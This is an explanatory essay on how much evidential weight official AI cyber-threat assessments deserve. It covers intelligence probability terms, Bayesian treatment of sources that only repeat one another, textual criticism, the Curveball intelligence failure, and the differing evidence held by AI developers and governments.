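# How much weight official threat assessments of AI capability deserve

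## What are official assessments of AI capability, and what do they claim?

An official assessment of AI capability is a government body's published judgement about what AI systems can do or what threat they pose. Intelligence agencies, cyber security agencies and government testing institutes all publish them, and many of those from 2025 and 2026 concern hacking. Developers, the companies that build AI models, also publish on this subject. When Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others release a major new model, they publish a system card, which describes the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Some also publish threat reports about misuse that their own staff have found on their services.

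Developers and governments often make the same alarming claim about an AI model, and readers must decide whether to count it as one piece of evidence or two. Suppose a developer announces in April that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and an agency announces the same in May. The agency's announcement is a second piece of evidence if its staff ran the model themselves on software they chose, but not if they only repeated the developer's claim, and the wording could be identical in either case.

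### Four kinds of official output

Government bodies make claims about AI in at least four kinds of publication, and the standard of evidence they apply varies from one kind to another.

An intelligence judgement is a conclusion, usually about the future, that analysts draw from secret and open material. In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the group of American intelligence agencies, published one such judgement, the *Annual Threat Assessment* it must give Congress each year. Another is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated 7 May 2025, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" in the period to 2027.

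Test reports contain measurements of what AI models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign ones. In a capability test, staff give a model tasks and record which ones it completes. Hacking tasks may run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks can do no damage. Testers may also work as a red team, attacking a system or trying to get round a model's safeguards to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing time, so a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. The main result in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is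 the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

Agencies write public warnings to make people act. The NCSC's December 2026 blog post, for example, is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026, which Computer Weekly covered the same day in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

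Remarks by ministers and legislators are the loosest of the four. In May 2025, Tech Monitor reported, the British cabinet minister Pat McFadden told the NCSC's annual conference that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, which he said showed that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. The document was the NCSC's assessment to 2027. The assessment, the press release and the speech all drew on one piece of analysis, but a reader who saw all three might count them as separate official warnings. This double counting can happen within a government, even when no developer is involved.

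### The AI pages of the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The US intelligence agencies published their 2026 threat assessment on 18 March, as their chiefs testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. They had stopped adding new information on 14 March. The assessment deals mainly with threats over the following year, and about one of its more than thirty pages covers AI.

The U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". Armed forces have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions, which the agencies regard as a significant shift in warfare. They say it could help design weapons, influence cyber operations in attack and defence, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and that it already helps their own analysts work through immense datasets. They also say that humans must keep control of the machines, and that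 engineers must reduce the risks of autonomy before these applications are broadly deployed. According to the agencies, the United States leads in AI, and the largest models depend on advanced chips, which come from few regions. They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030.

The agencies report no measurements of any AI model, name no model or developer, and cite no tests. They write that AI's impact "will increase" and that AI "has the potential" to do various things, without using "likely" or "probably" or stating how confident they are. Elsewhere in the same document, they do give numbers and likelihoods. They estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland now and that more than 16,000 will by 2035, and they judge that hostile cyber actors "almost certainly" will continue their activities. The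 cyber pages do not mention AI, though a reader might expect them to cover AI-assisted hacking.

This document is an unclassified survey of global threats, and American intelligence agencies offer policymakers more in a classified setting. They may therefore have measurements of AI capability that they have not published. For an outsider, the document is decent evidence that the agencies regard AI as strategically important and China as the main rival, but it provides almost no evidence about what any particular model can do.

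According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), US intelligence agencies gave AI far more prominence in their 2026 assessment than in 2024 or 2025, but almost entirely dropped election interference and disinformation, which had drawn much comment in 2024. The agencies may have changed their minds about that danger or merely stopped writing about it; the AI page contains no explanation. At the hearing, Tulsi Gabbard, who testified as Director of National Intelligence, gave one concrete case, a data-extortion operation of August 2025 whose perpetrators had used "an AI tool". The case does not appear in the assessment's pages on AI or cyber threats.

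### Capability, use and harm

Official assessments often combine three different claims: what a model can do in a test, what attackers do with it, and what harm will follow. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (23 April 2026), advice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes all three in a few lines. It says that frontier models have shown they can discover software vulnerabilities, that malicious actors can use those vulnerabilities to exploit systems faster and on a larger scale, and that the threat to organisations will therefore change.

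Each step in a threat assessment needs its own evidence. A capability test can support a claim about what a model can do, though AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure even of that. An agency also needs incident data, seized tools or intercepted messages to establish that a criminal group has the model, has got past its safeguards and prefers it to methods that already work.

The NCSC's annual review of November 2026 illustrates the gap between AI capability and its use in attacks. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and social engineering, although AISI had by then been measuring steep gains in model capability for well over a year. Attackers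 may still have been using AI, since a criminal can use a model to write an ordinary phishing email. But inferring a rise in attacks from a doubling time in a capability test requires further evidence.

Harm also depends on the defenders. In May 2025, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in security measures. Quoting this judgement without its condition changes the forecast, because the unconditional chance may be quite different. To use invented numbers, if the chance of greater vulnerability is 45% with a lag and 10% without one, and the chance of a lag is 60%, then the overall chance is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10%, or 31%.

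### How to read "highly likely"

Words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in intelligence writing. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for analysts across government, maintains a "probability yardstick". *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (PHIA, 2025) explains it. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in its current form in 2015. The two scales differ slightly.

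| UK term (PHIA) | UK range | US terms (ODNI) | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | about 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
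| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of these terms are stronger or weaker than they sound. "Realistic possibility" suggests an outside chance in ordinary English, but on the yardstick it means just short of even. When the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, it meant there was a chance of roughly one in four to one in three that they would arrive, which is too high to ignore. (The section on accuracy covers whether the British forecasts came true.) Readers can also use the ranges to work out how often an agency should expect to be wrong. One or two in ten "highly likely" judgements ought to fail, so an agency whose "highly likely" forecasts always came true would be choosing its words too cautiously.

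A probability is of little use unless someone can later check whether the event happened. In its *Common Analytical Standards*, PHIA (2025) asks for judgements that evidence could in principle refute, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. One forecast in the 2026 annual review comes fairly close to this standard. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 critical infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack in which the malware uses AI, although people will argue over what counts as using AI. In another chapter of the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but it is hard to imagine what would show that to be false.

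PHIA distinguishes likelihood, which concerns whether a statement is true, from analytical confidence, which concerns how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. Analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. Two analysts might both write "likely", one after fifty incident reports and the other after a single informant's story, but new information could soon overturn the second judgement.

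The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Analysts also mix them up. In a paper based on information up to April 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies defined confidence levels inconsistently and seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. They also pointed out that the two scales are not fully independent, since it makes no sense to say that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement.

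The public text of the NCSC's assessment to 2027 contains many likelihood terms but no confidence rating. The closest it comes to one is a remark that the field is changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely". Under PHIA's criteria, a fast-moving subject is a reason for lower confidence, so there is reason to treat even the "almost certain" judgements with some caution.

Besides tying words such as "likely" to percentages, ICD 203 sets rules on sources and reasoning that matter for AI assessments. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the first version followed in 2007. The current text requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's motives and possible bias, to separate information from assumption, and to explain how a judgement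 differs from earlier ones. Under this standard, an analyst who relies on a developer's account of its own model should tell the reader that the developer has a commercial interest. The directive binds only intelligence agencies, so ministers, senators and testing institutes can use "likely" without a fixed meaning.

Press releases and news reports can change an assessment's careful wording, so only the assessment itself is a safe guide to what an agency judged. The annual review used "highly likely", or 80–90%, but the headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief*, dropped the hedge and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) has "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in the first sentence, where "likely" would mean 55–75% on the yardstick. A change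 in May 2025 was worse. The analysts had written that "there is a risk" of developers putting a quick release before security, a phrase that is not on the yardstick, but the NCSC's press release told the public that developers "will almost certainly" put speed first.

### Where the evidence came from

A reader can't tell from this vocabulary whether an official claim adds anything to a developer's claim. That depends on how the officials came to believe it, which can happen in four main ways.

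Officials repeat a developer's claim when they pass it on without checking it. They endorse it when they pass it on after their experts have studied it and judged it credible, but without a new test. In an independent test, a government body designs, runs and interprets a measurement of the model itself. An agency may also have its own intelligence, which is evidence it gathers from sources other than the developer, such as intercepts, seized systems or incident data like the NCSC's count of 80 nationally significant incidents.

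These labels apply to single claims, because one document can contain all four. They can be hard to assign. For example, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* introduces Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a model "attracting attention from cyber security experts". This could be the beginning of an endorsement, if the agency's own specialists are among those experts and have examined Anthropic's evidence, or repetition, if the agency has merely noticed the excitement.

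Agencies also don't usually tell the public which sources support which claims. In their May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC's analysts state that they combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. They say the same in its November 2026 successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. "Industry knowledge" could mean a security firm's records of real break-ins or a developer's description of its own product. The assessment to 2027 gives no source for any of its key judgements, so a reader cannot tell which of them would still be supported without the developers' claims.

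## When does a second report add evidence, and when does it only repeat the first?

A reader who doesn't know where an official claim came from can easily give it too much weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much. It is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When a report comes in, the reader should update like this, with P standing for probability:

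new odds = old odds × P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is equally probable either way, so the odds don't change.

### A developer's claim and an official one

In the earlier example, a developer announces in April that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Before the announcement, a reader gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. The reader thinks the developer would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true, allowing for the chance that it would keep quiet for security reasons, and 0.3 if the claim were false, since its staff might misread their tests or want publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds rise from 0.25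 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance.

When the agency makes the same announcement in May, the reader multiplies the odds again, but the new ratio has to allow for what the reader already knows. If D is the developer's announcement and A is the agency's, then:

odds after both = odds before × P(D, if true) / P(D, if false) × P(A, if true and given D) / P(A, if false and given D)

The condition "given D" matters because the agency may only be repeating the developer. If the agency's press office passes on every announcement of this kind, its statement was certain once the developer had spoken, whether or not the model can do what the developer claims. The last ratio is then 1/1, and the reader should stay at 43%. A reader who wrongly treats the agency as an independent source, as reliable as the developer, will multiply the odds by 3 again and reach 69%.

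| What the agency did | P(A, if true and given D) | P(A, if false and given D) | Ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim automatically | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Repeated it, but the reader counts a fresh source | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 69% (a mistake) |
| Endorsed it after experts judged it credible | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 60% |
| Tested the model itself | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 86% |

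All these numbers are invented, and the ratio for a real agency could be higher or lower. The 0.8 for the test allows for poor elicitation, and the 0.1 allows for a badly designed task that a weak model could pass.

If the agency had run the test and reported that the model failed, contradicting the developer, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2/0.9, and the reader's belief would have dropped from 43% to 14%. A report that automatically repeats the developer's claim can't raise the reader's belief, because it could never have lowered it.

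### When the reader can't tell which it is

It is often unclear where the claim in an official statement came from. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the agency repeats such claims automatically and a 30% chance that it ran the test above and would have spoken only if the model passed. The probability of the agency's statement is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 if the claim is true, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 if it is false. The ratio of the two is about 1.29, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 43% to only 49%.

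When the agency agrees with the developer, it is more likely to have only repeated the developer's claim. An agency that repeats everything always agrees, whereas a test, on the reader's numbers, had only a 40% chance of supporting the claim. The chance that the agency ran a test therefore falls from 30% to about 15%. The reader gets 49% by giving 15% of the weight to the 86% that a test would justify and the rest to the original 43%. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 and a chance of 70%, which is far too high because it ignores how agreement changes the chance that the agency ran a test.

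Even a modest suspicion that a second report only repeats the first should lower a reader's confidence considerably. A reader who is 90% sure that there was a test should be 76% confident in the claim, ten points lower than if the test were certain. An agency that did run a test can therefore help its readers a lot by adding one sentence about who ran it and how, provided they believe it.

### Followers who would agree whatever the truth

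Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether counting the experts on each side helps. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, which makes each follower exactly as reliable as the guru. If every reliable person deserved some weight, the guru's opinion would become more credible with each new convert. A well-known model of consensus by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner has this result, which Goldman thought plainly wrong.

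His proof uses the formula above. A follower who is certain to adopt the guru's belief will do so whether the belief is true or false, so each follower contributes a factor of 1/1 to the likelihood ratio and leaves it unchanged, however many followers there are.

Goldman's argument also applies to followers who only sometimes go along with a source. He defined a "non-discriminating reflector" as someone who is just as likely to go along with a source when it is wrong as when it is right, whether that likelihood is 80% or 40%. An agency that repeats four in ten developer announcements, choosing the ones that suit its publicity plans, adds no more evidence than an agency that repeats them all.

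A second report adds evidence only if its source is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Someone may bypass the original source, as a separate eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. Or someone may start from the original source's reasons, look for objections that source never considered, and agree only after answering them. Independent tests of an AI model work in the first way, and serious endorsements of an existing assessment work in the second.

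Two good witnesses will usually agree because both respond to the facts, so agreement is not suspicious in itself. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that if each is right five times in six on yes-or-no questions, they must agree at least two times in three. The worry is only about agreement that would have happened even if the claim had been false.

### Good judges of meteorologists

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejected Goldman's principle because he thought the formal argument for it depended on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that learning that a follower shares a guru's belief never makes the claim more probable. But suppose people repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know that her past forecasts were good. They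 may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at forecasting themselves, so someone who has never heard of her learns something from their reliance on her.

Coady has also defended rumours, Goldman's other example of repetition that adds no evidence. In *Rumour Has It* (2006), he called the usual arguments against believing them extremely weak. He has a point, since people who pass on only the rumours they find plausible act as a filter, though how well they filter depends on what they know.

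In a related argument, Jennifer Lackey's 2013 chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* held that one person's belief can depend completely on another's and still count as extra support, provided the dependence is "autonomous". An autonomous believer assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the claim with what she already knows. In an example that Alves and Posselt adapt from her, a food analyst accepts a colleague's finding that a pizza contained gluten. The analyst wasn't there for the laboratory work, but she knows her colleague's record and would have objected to a result that made no sense. Lackey replied that the guru's followers are irrational to believe so blindly, so they are not the expert's equals and their case shows nothing about agreement among equals.

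Barnett replied to Lackey with the case of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad copies blindly, anyone who knows this can predict that the two answers will match, so his answer adds no evidence. If he checks what he copies and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, his agreement adds some evidence. Assuming he never changes a correct answer, he will agree with probability 1 if Beth is right and 0.5 if she is wrong, which gives a ratio of 2, the same as the endorsement in the table. But if he looks over every answer and never changes any, his agreement again adds nothing.

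Chad might instead judge whether Beth is good at logic and copy her only if he thinks so. An observer then learns something from his agreement with her, as Lackey and Coady would expect, unless the observer already knows that Chad trusts Beth and so was bound to agree. In Barnett's view, the evidence is Chad's good opinion of Beth, and that opinion would be equally strong evidence if he fell ill and missed the exam.

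If an agency's experts have examined how a developer tests its models and come away impressed, readers should trust the developer more, but they should make that adjustment only once. If the agency then repeats the developer's next five announcements without checking them, the repetitions add no evidence, because readers have already taken the agency's good opinion into account.

People's judgements can also depend on each other without any copying. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people use the same method to tell the sex of a chick, and all conclude that it is male. The method is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. An onlooker should be 90% confident, no more than if one person had made the judgement, because everyone who uses the method on that chick will get the same answer, right or wrong. Likewise, two government institutes that never communicate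 could make the same error about an AI model if they both use the same flawed set of tasks. Their agreement would be good evidence that neither had made a mistake in running the tasks, but it couldn't show that the tasks measure the right thing.

An official summary can be more reliable than any of its sources and still add no evidence. Barnett imagines a student who surveys three able friends and adopts the most popular answer. She may well do better than any of the three, but her answer is worthless to someone who has already seen theirs. Similarly, an agency that summarises several developers' reports gives further evidence only to people who haven't read them.

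Goldman's arithmetic is still correct despite the criticism. Coady's good judges of meteorologists are more likely to pass on a forecast if it comes from a good forecaster, and therefore if it is true. So for a listener who is unsure about the forecaster, they are not non-discriminating reflectors. Coady and Lackey do show that few people follow others as blindly as the guru's disciples, so it would be a mistake to give an official statement no weight merely because the claim began with a developer. The statement deserves extra weight to the extent that the officials would have kept quiet or disagreed if the developer had been wrong.

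### Sources that may be unreliable

The worked example used a fixed ratio of 3 for the developer. But readers are often unsure how far to trust a developer, and each claim it makes can also change how much they trust it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In the simplest version of their model, a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and says yes with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true.

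Suppose, as in the worked example, that there is a 60% chance the developer is reliable and a 75% chance that an unreliable developer would make the announcement. If the claim is true, the chance of an announcement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. If the claim is false, only an unreliable developer would announce it, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

The announcement raises the chance that the claim is true from 20% to 43%, but it lowers the chance that the developer is reliable from 60% to 29%. The developer seems less reliable because the reader thought the claim improbable. If a second witness of the same quality, whose reliability is independent of the developer's, then makes the same claim, the chance that it is true rises to 69% and the chance that the developer is reliable recovers to 46%. So 69% is correct for two independent witnesses, but the reader who reached it by counting a repetition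 had counted one witness twice.

A second report from the same witness adds much less evidence. If the developer makes two announcements, and an unreliable developer decides each one by a new coin toss, the combined ratio is about 3.7 and the reader's probability ends at 48%. If an unreliable witness would always say yes, as a fabricator with something to gain might, the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, whether there is one report or a hundred.

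Bovens and Hartmann also found an exception to the common view that varied evidence is better. Suppose each source has only a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report just 10% of the time. Two positive reports from one source then have a combined ratio of about 44, against 28 for one from each of two separate sources. An unreliable source would seldom give two positive reports by luck, so two of them suggest that the source is reliable. This could matter for a measuring instrument whose errors are random. It matters less for alarming claims about AI, because a developer that wants attention, or an agency that wants people to take precautions, may readily make such claims even when they are false.

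The model also quantifies Coady's point. Imagine an agency that can't test AI models but judges developers well. It agrees with every claim from a reliable developer and 40% of those from unreliable ones. Given the announcement, the chance that the developer is reliable is two-thirds if the claim is true and zero if it is false. The agency will then agree with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The ratio is again 2, so an agency's agreement can support the 60% in the table even if the agency never tested the AI model.

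### Shared errors reveal a shared source

Readers usually have to infer from the documents themselves whether one author copied another. Editors of ancient texts have long had this problem. Many classical works survive only in copies of earlier copies, and to recover the original, an editor has to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Nineteenth-century scholars now associated with the German philologist Karl Lachmann developed a method for this, and Paul Maas stated it compactly in *Textkritik* (1927).

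The key rule is that shared errors reveal a shared source. A correct word found in two manuscripts shows little about their relationship, because scribes who faithfully copied different sources would both have it. If two manuscripts share a strange mistake, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a manuscript that already had it. Maas also told editors to set aside any manuscript that derives entirely from another surviving one. Such a copy, however old or handsome, adds no evidence about the original, for the same reason that the guru's followers add none.

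A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct statement. Suppose one document contains an odd mistake. An author working separately might make the same mistake one time in a hundred, while an author copying from that document might reproduce it nine times in ten. Finding the mistake in a second document therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 90, the ratio of those two probabilities. A correct and well-known fact would appear in nearly every competent document on the subject, copied or not, so its ratio is close to 1 and finding it in both documents barely changes the odds.

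The NCSC's press release of May 2025 shows how the rule might apply to official assessments. It strengthened the analysts' "there is a risk" to "will almost certainly". If a later article or speech says that developers will "almost certainly" put speed before security, it probably relies on the press release, or on another source that did, even if it cites the assessment. Finding the same misnamed test, wrong date or misplaced decimal point in a system card and an official warning would be just as strong a sign that the two were not independent.

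Two authors can make the same error without copying. Two scribes can each skip a line because two lines begin with the same word, and two officials can share a popular misconception. Careful copyists also correct mistakes, so the absence of shared errors is only weak evidence that two authors worked separately.

### Curveball

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one source's claim reaches them by several routes and they mistake the repetition for confirmation. For example, an agency might tell a newspaper something, an allied service might repeat the story in its own report, and the agency might then cite that report as support. The best-documented case of agencies mistaking a single informant for a broad body of evidence concerns Iraq's supposed biological weapons. The main account is the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, the official US inquiry that reported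 in March 2005.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Almost all their information about the mobile facilities came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which shared them with the CIA (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). The CIA worked from English translations of German texts. The Germans refused to let American officers question Curveball, and only one American, a Defense Department officer, met him before the war. Curveball was a fabricator. After the war, investigators found that he had been out of Iraq at times when he claimed to have done weapons work there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed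 on a ‘Curveball’*.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. In December 2000, American analysts still wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had made biological agents, and added that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile units to produce them.

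The number of reports may have contributed to this. The WMD Commission found that a "daily drumbeat" of reports to the President gave an impression of confirmation even when all of them came from one source. A small mistake on each report would have been enough. If an analyst treated each of 100 reports as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, the odds would grow more than 130-fold, raising a 20% probability to 97%.

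The analysts had three other informants on the mobile facilities, with one report each. One was another asylum seeker, who took back his story in October 2003. The second had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. The public version of the inquiry gives few details of the third. The October 2002 estimate nevertheless attributed the judgement to "multiple sensitive sources". When Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness, nobody had told him that one of them was a known fabricator.

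Several organisations had handled Curveball's claims by then, but not all of them had checked the claims. The DIA's collectors told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts had to decide whether to believe him. A German representative had reportedly told a CIA division chief that Curveball was possibly a fabricator. The division chief thought at first that this was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other streams of reporting and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

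CIA analysts examined his descriptions and found them detailed and technically sound, and American contractors replicated his design and found that it worked. This was some evidence that such a plant was possible, but very little that Iraq had built one, since a competent liar would also describe a plant that worked. Other information confirmed the locations of some sites he had described, but one CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. The October 2002 estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible, though a lay reader would have taken the word as a judgement of the man himself. The value of an endorsement depends on what the experts checked, and here they had mostly checked things that would have looked the same if he were lying.

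The analysts also explained away evidence that could have exposed him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly took, but the analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The CIA wrote to a senior policymaker that United Nations inspectors had searched for years without finding the mobile units, and took this as a sign that the units were well hidden. Even expert analysts come close to being Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors if they would accept a claim no matter what the satellites and inspectors found.

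In May 2003, after the invasion, the CIA presented two captured trailers as probable mobile weapons plants. Officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, who identified components like those he had described. So his story and the CIA's reading of the trailers each served as evidence for the other. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated in Iraq after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

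The WMD Commission criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and had hidden weapons programmes before. Powell could not have known from the words "multiple sensitive sources" that nearly everything rested on one man. Readers of official AI assessments are sometimes better placed to spot a shared source, because developers publish many of their claims. Anyone can compare a system card with an official warning and look for the same examples, figures and mistakes.

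## What evidence does each side have that the other lacks?

An official statement about AI is most valuable when it rests on evidence that the developer doesn't have. Developers know most about their own models and customers, while governments know most about attackers, victims and weapons. They share some of this knowledge, so an agency's evidence may have come from a developer, or a developer's warning from an agency.

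### What developers know

A developer can study a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company uses it. It also has the training records, so it can check whether a model that solved a hacking task had already seen the solution in its training data. Outside testers usually can't check this, so they may mistake a memorized solution for hacking skill.

Developers also have versions of their models without safeguards. Testing these versions shows whether a model can't write an attack program or just refuses to, which would otherwise get the same score. Government testers sometimes get similar versions. The Decoder reported that AI companies give CAISI models with reduced safeguards. Developers are still better able to bring out a model's full capabilities, since their engineers know which prompts and tools suit it and can usually give it more computing time than a public body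 can afford.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers ask it to do. When a criminal uses the model, the company's investigators can read the requests, including failed attempts and plans that were never carried out, whereas a victim sees only the attack that reaches them.

But if the criminal runs the resulting program elsewhere, the developer may never learn whether it worked, whose network it entered or what it damaged. The developer also can't see what people do with rival models. Nobody has complete logs for open models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

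In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to commercial models without permission, so a developer may have a record of the requests but not know who made them.

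A developer's logs can therefore give the wrong idea of the trend in criminal use of AI. Suppose the number of criminals using AI doubles from 100 to 200 in a year, but the share using one company's service falls from 60% to 20% because its safeguards improve. The company would see 60 offenders in the first year and 40 in the second. It could truthfully report that misuse of its model fell, even though the total number of criminals using AI doubled.

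### What governments know

The NCSC learned of the rise from organisations in several sectors that had reported incidents. Its staff could name the software, chiefly a framework called Artex, and describe how the attackers used it. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. This is the NCSC's own intelligence, and no developer could have gathered it from its logs alone.

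Incident reports can mislead too. As Martin notes, the NCSC finds these frameworks easy to detect because they are noisy, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. If attackers switch to quieter tools, the number of reports could fall even as attacks become more common.

Officials don't always use this kind of evidence. Three weeks earlier, they were pointing to the surge of vulnerabilities that software makers were finding and fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Anyone can count published patches, so unlike the incident reports, this argument gave readers little they couldn't have found themselves.

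Intelligence agencies can also work out who is behind an attack by comparing a victim's evidence with intercepted messages and earlier operations. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has blamed hostile states for three-quarters of cyber attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An AI developer could hardly produce such a figure, since many of those attackers will never have used its model. But the figure excludes undetected attacks and doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

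Governments can also test models on their own large networks. In a British pilot called Project DROMOS, officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. They had planned to run it for four weeks but expanded it into live networks, where, Martin reports, it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". This evidence is useful because real networks contain old software and forgotten accounts that a cyber range may lack. It would be stronger if the government had published how many of the issues were real and how many an ordinary scanner would have found.

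Prosecutors and regulators have legal powers to demand a company's records, which may include test results that it chose not to publish. But in the United States, the government mostly relies on consent to test models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also ruled out using the scheme to require a licence or approval for new models.

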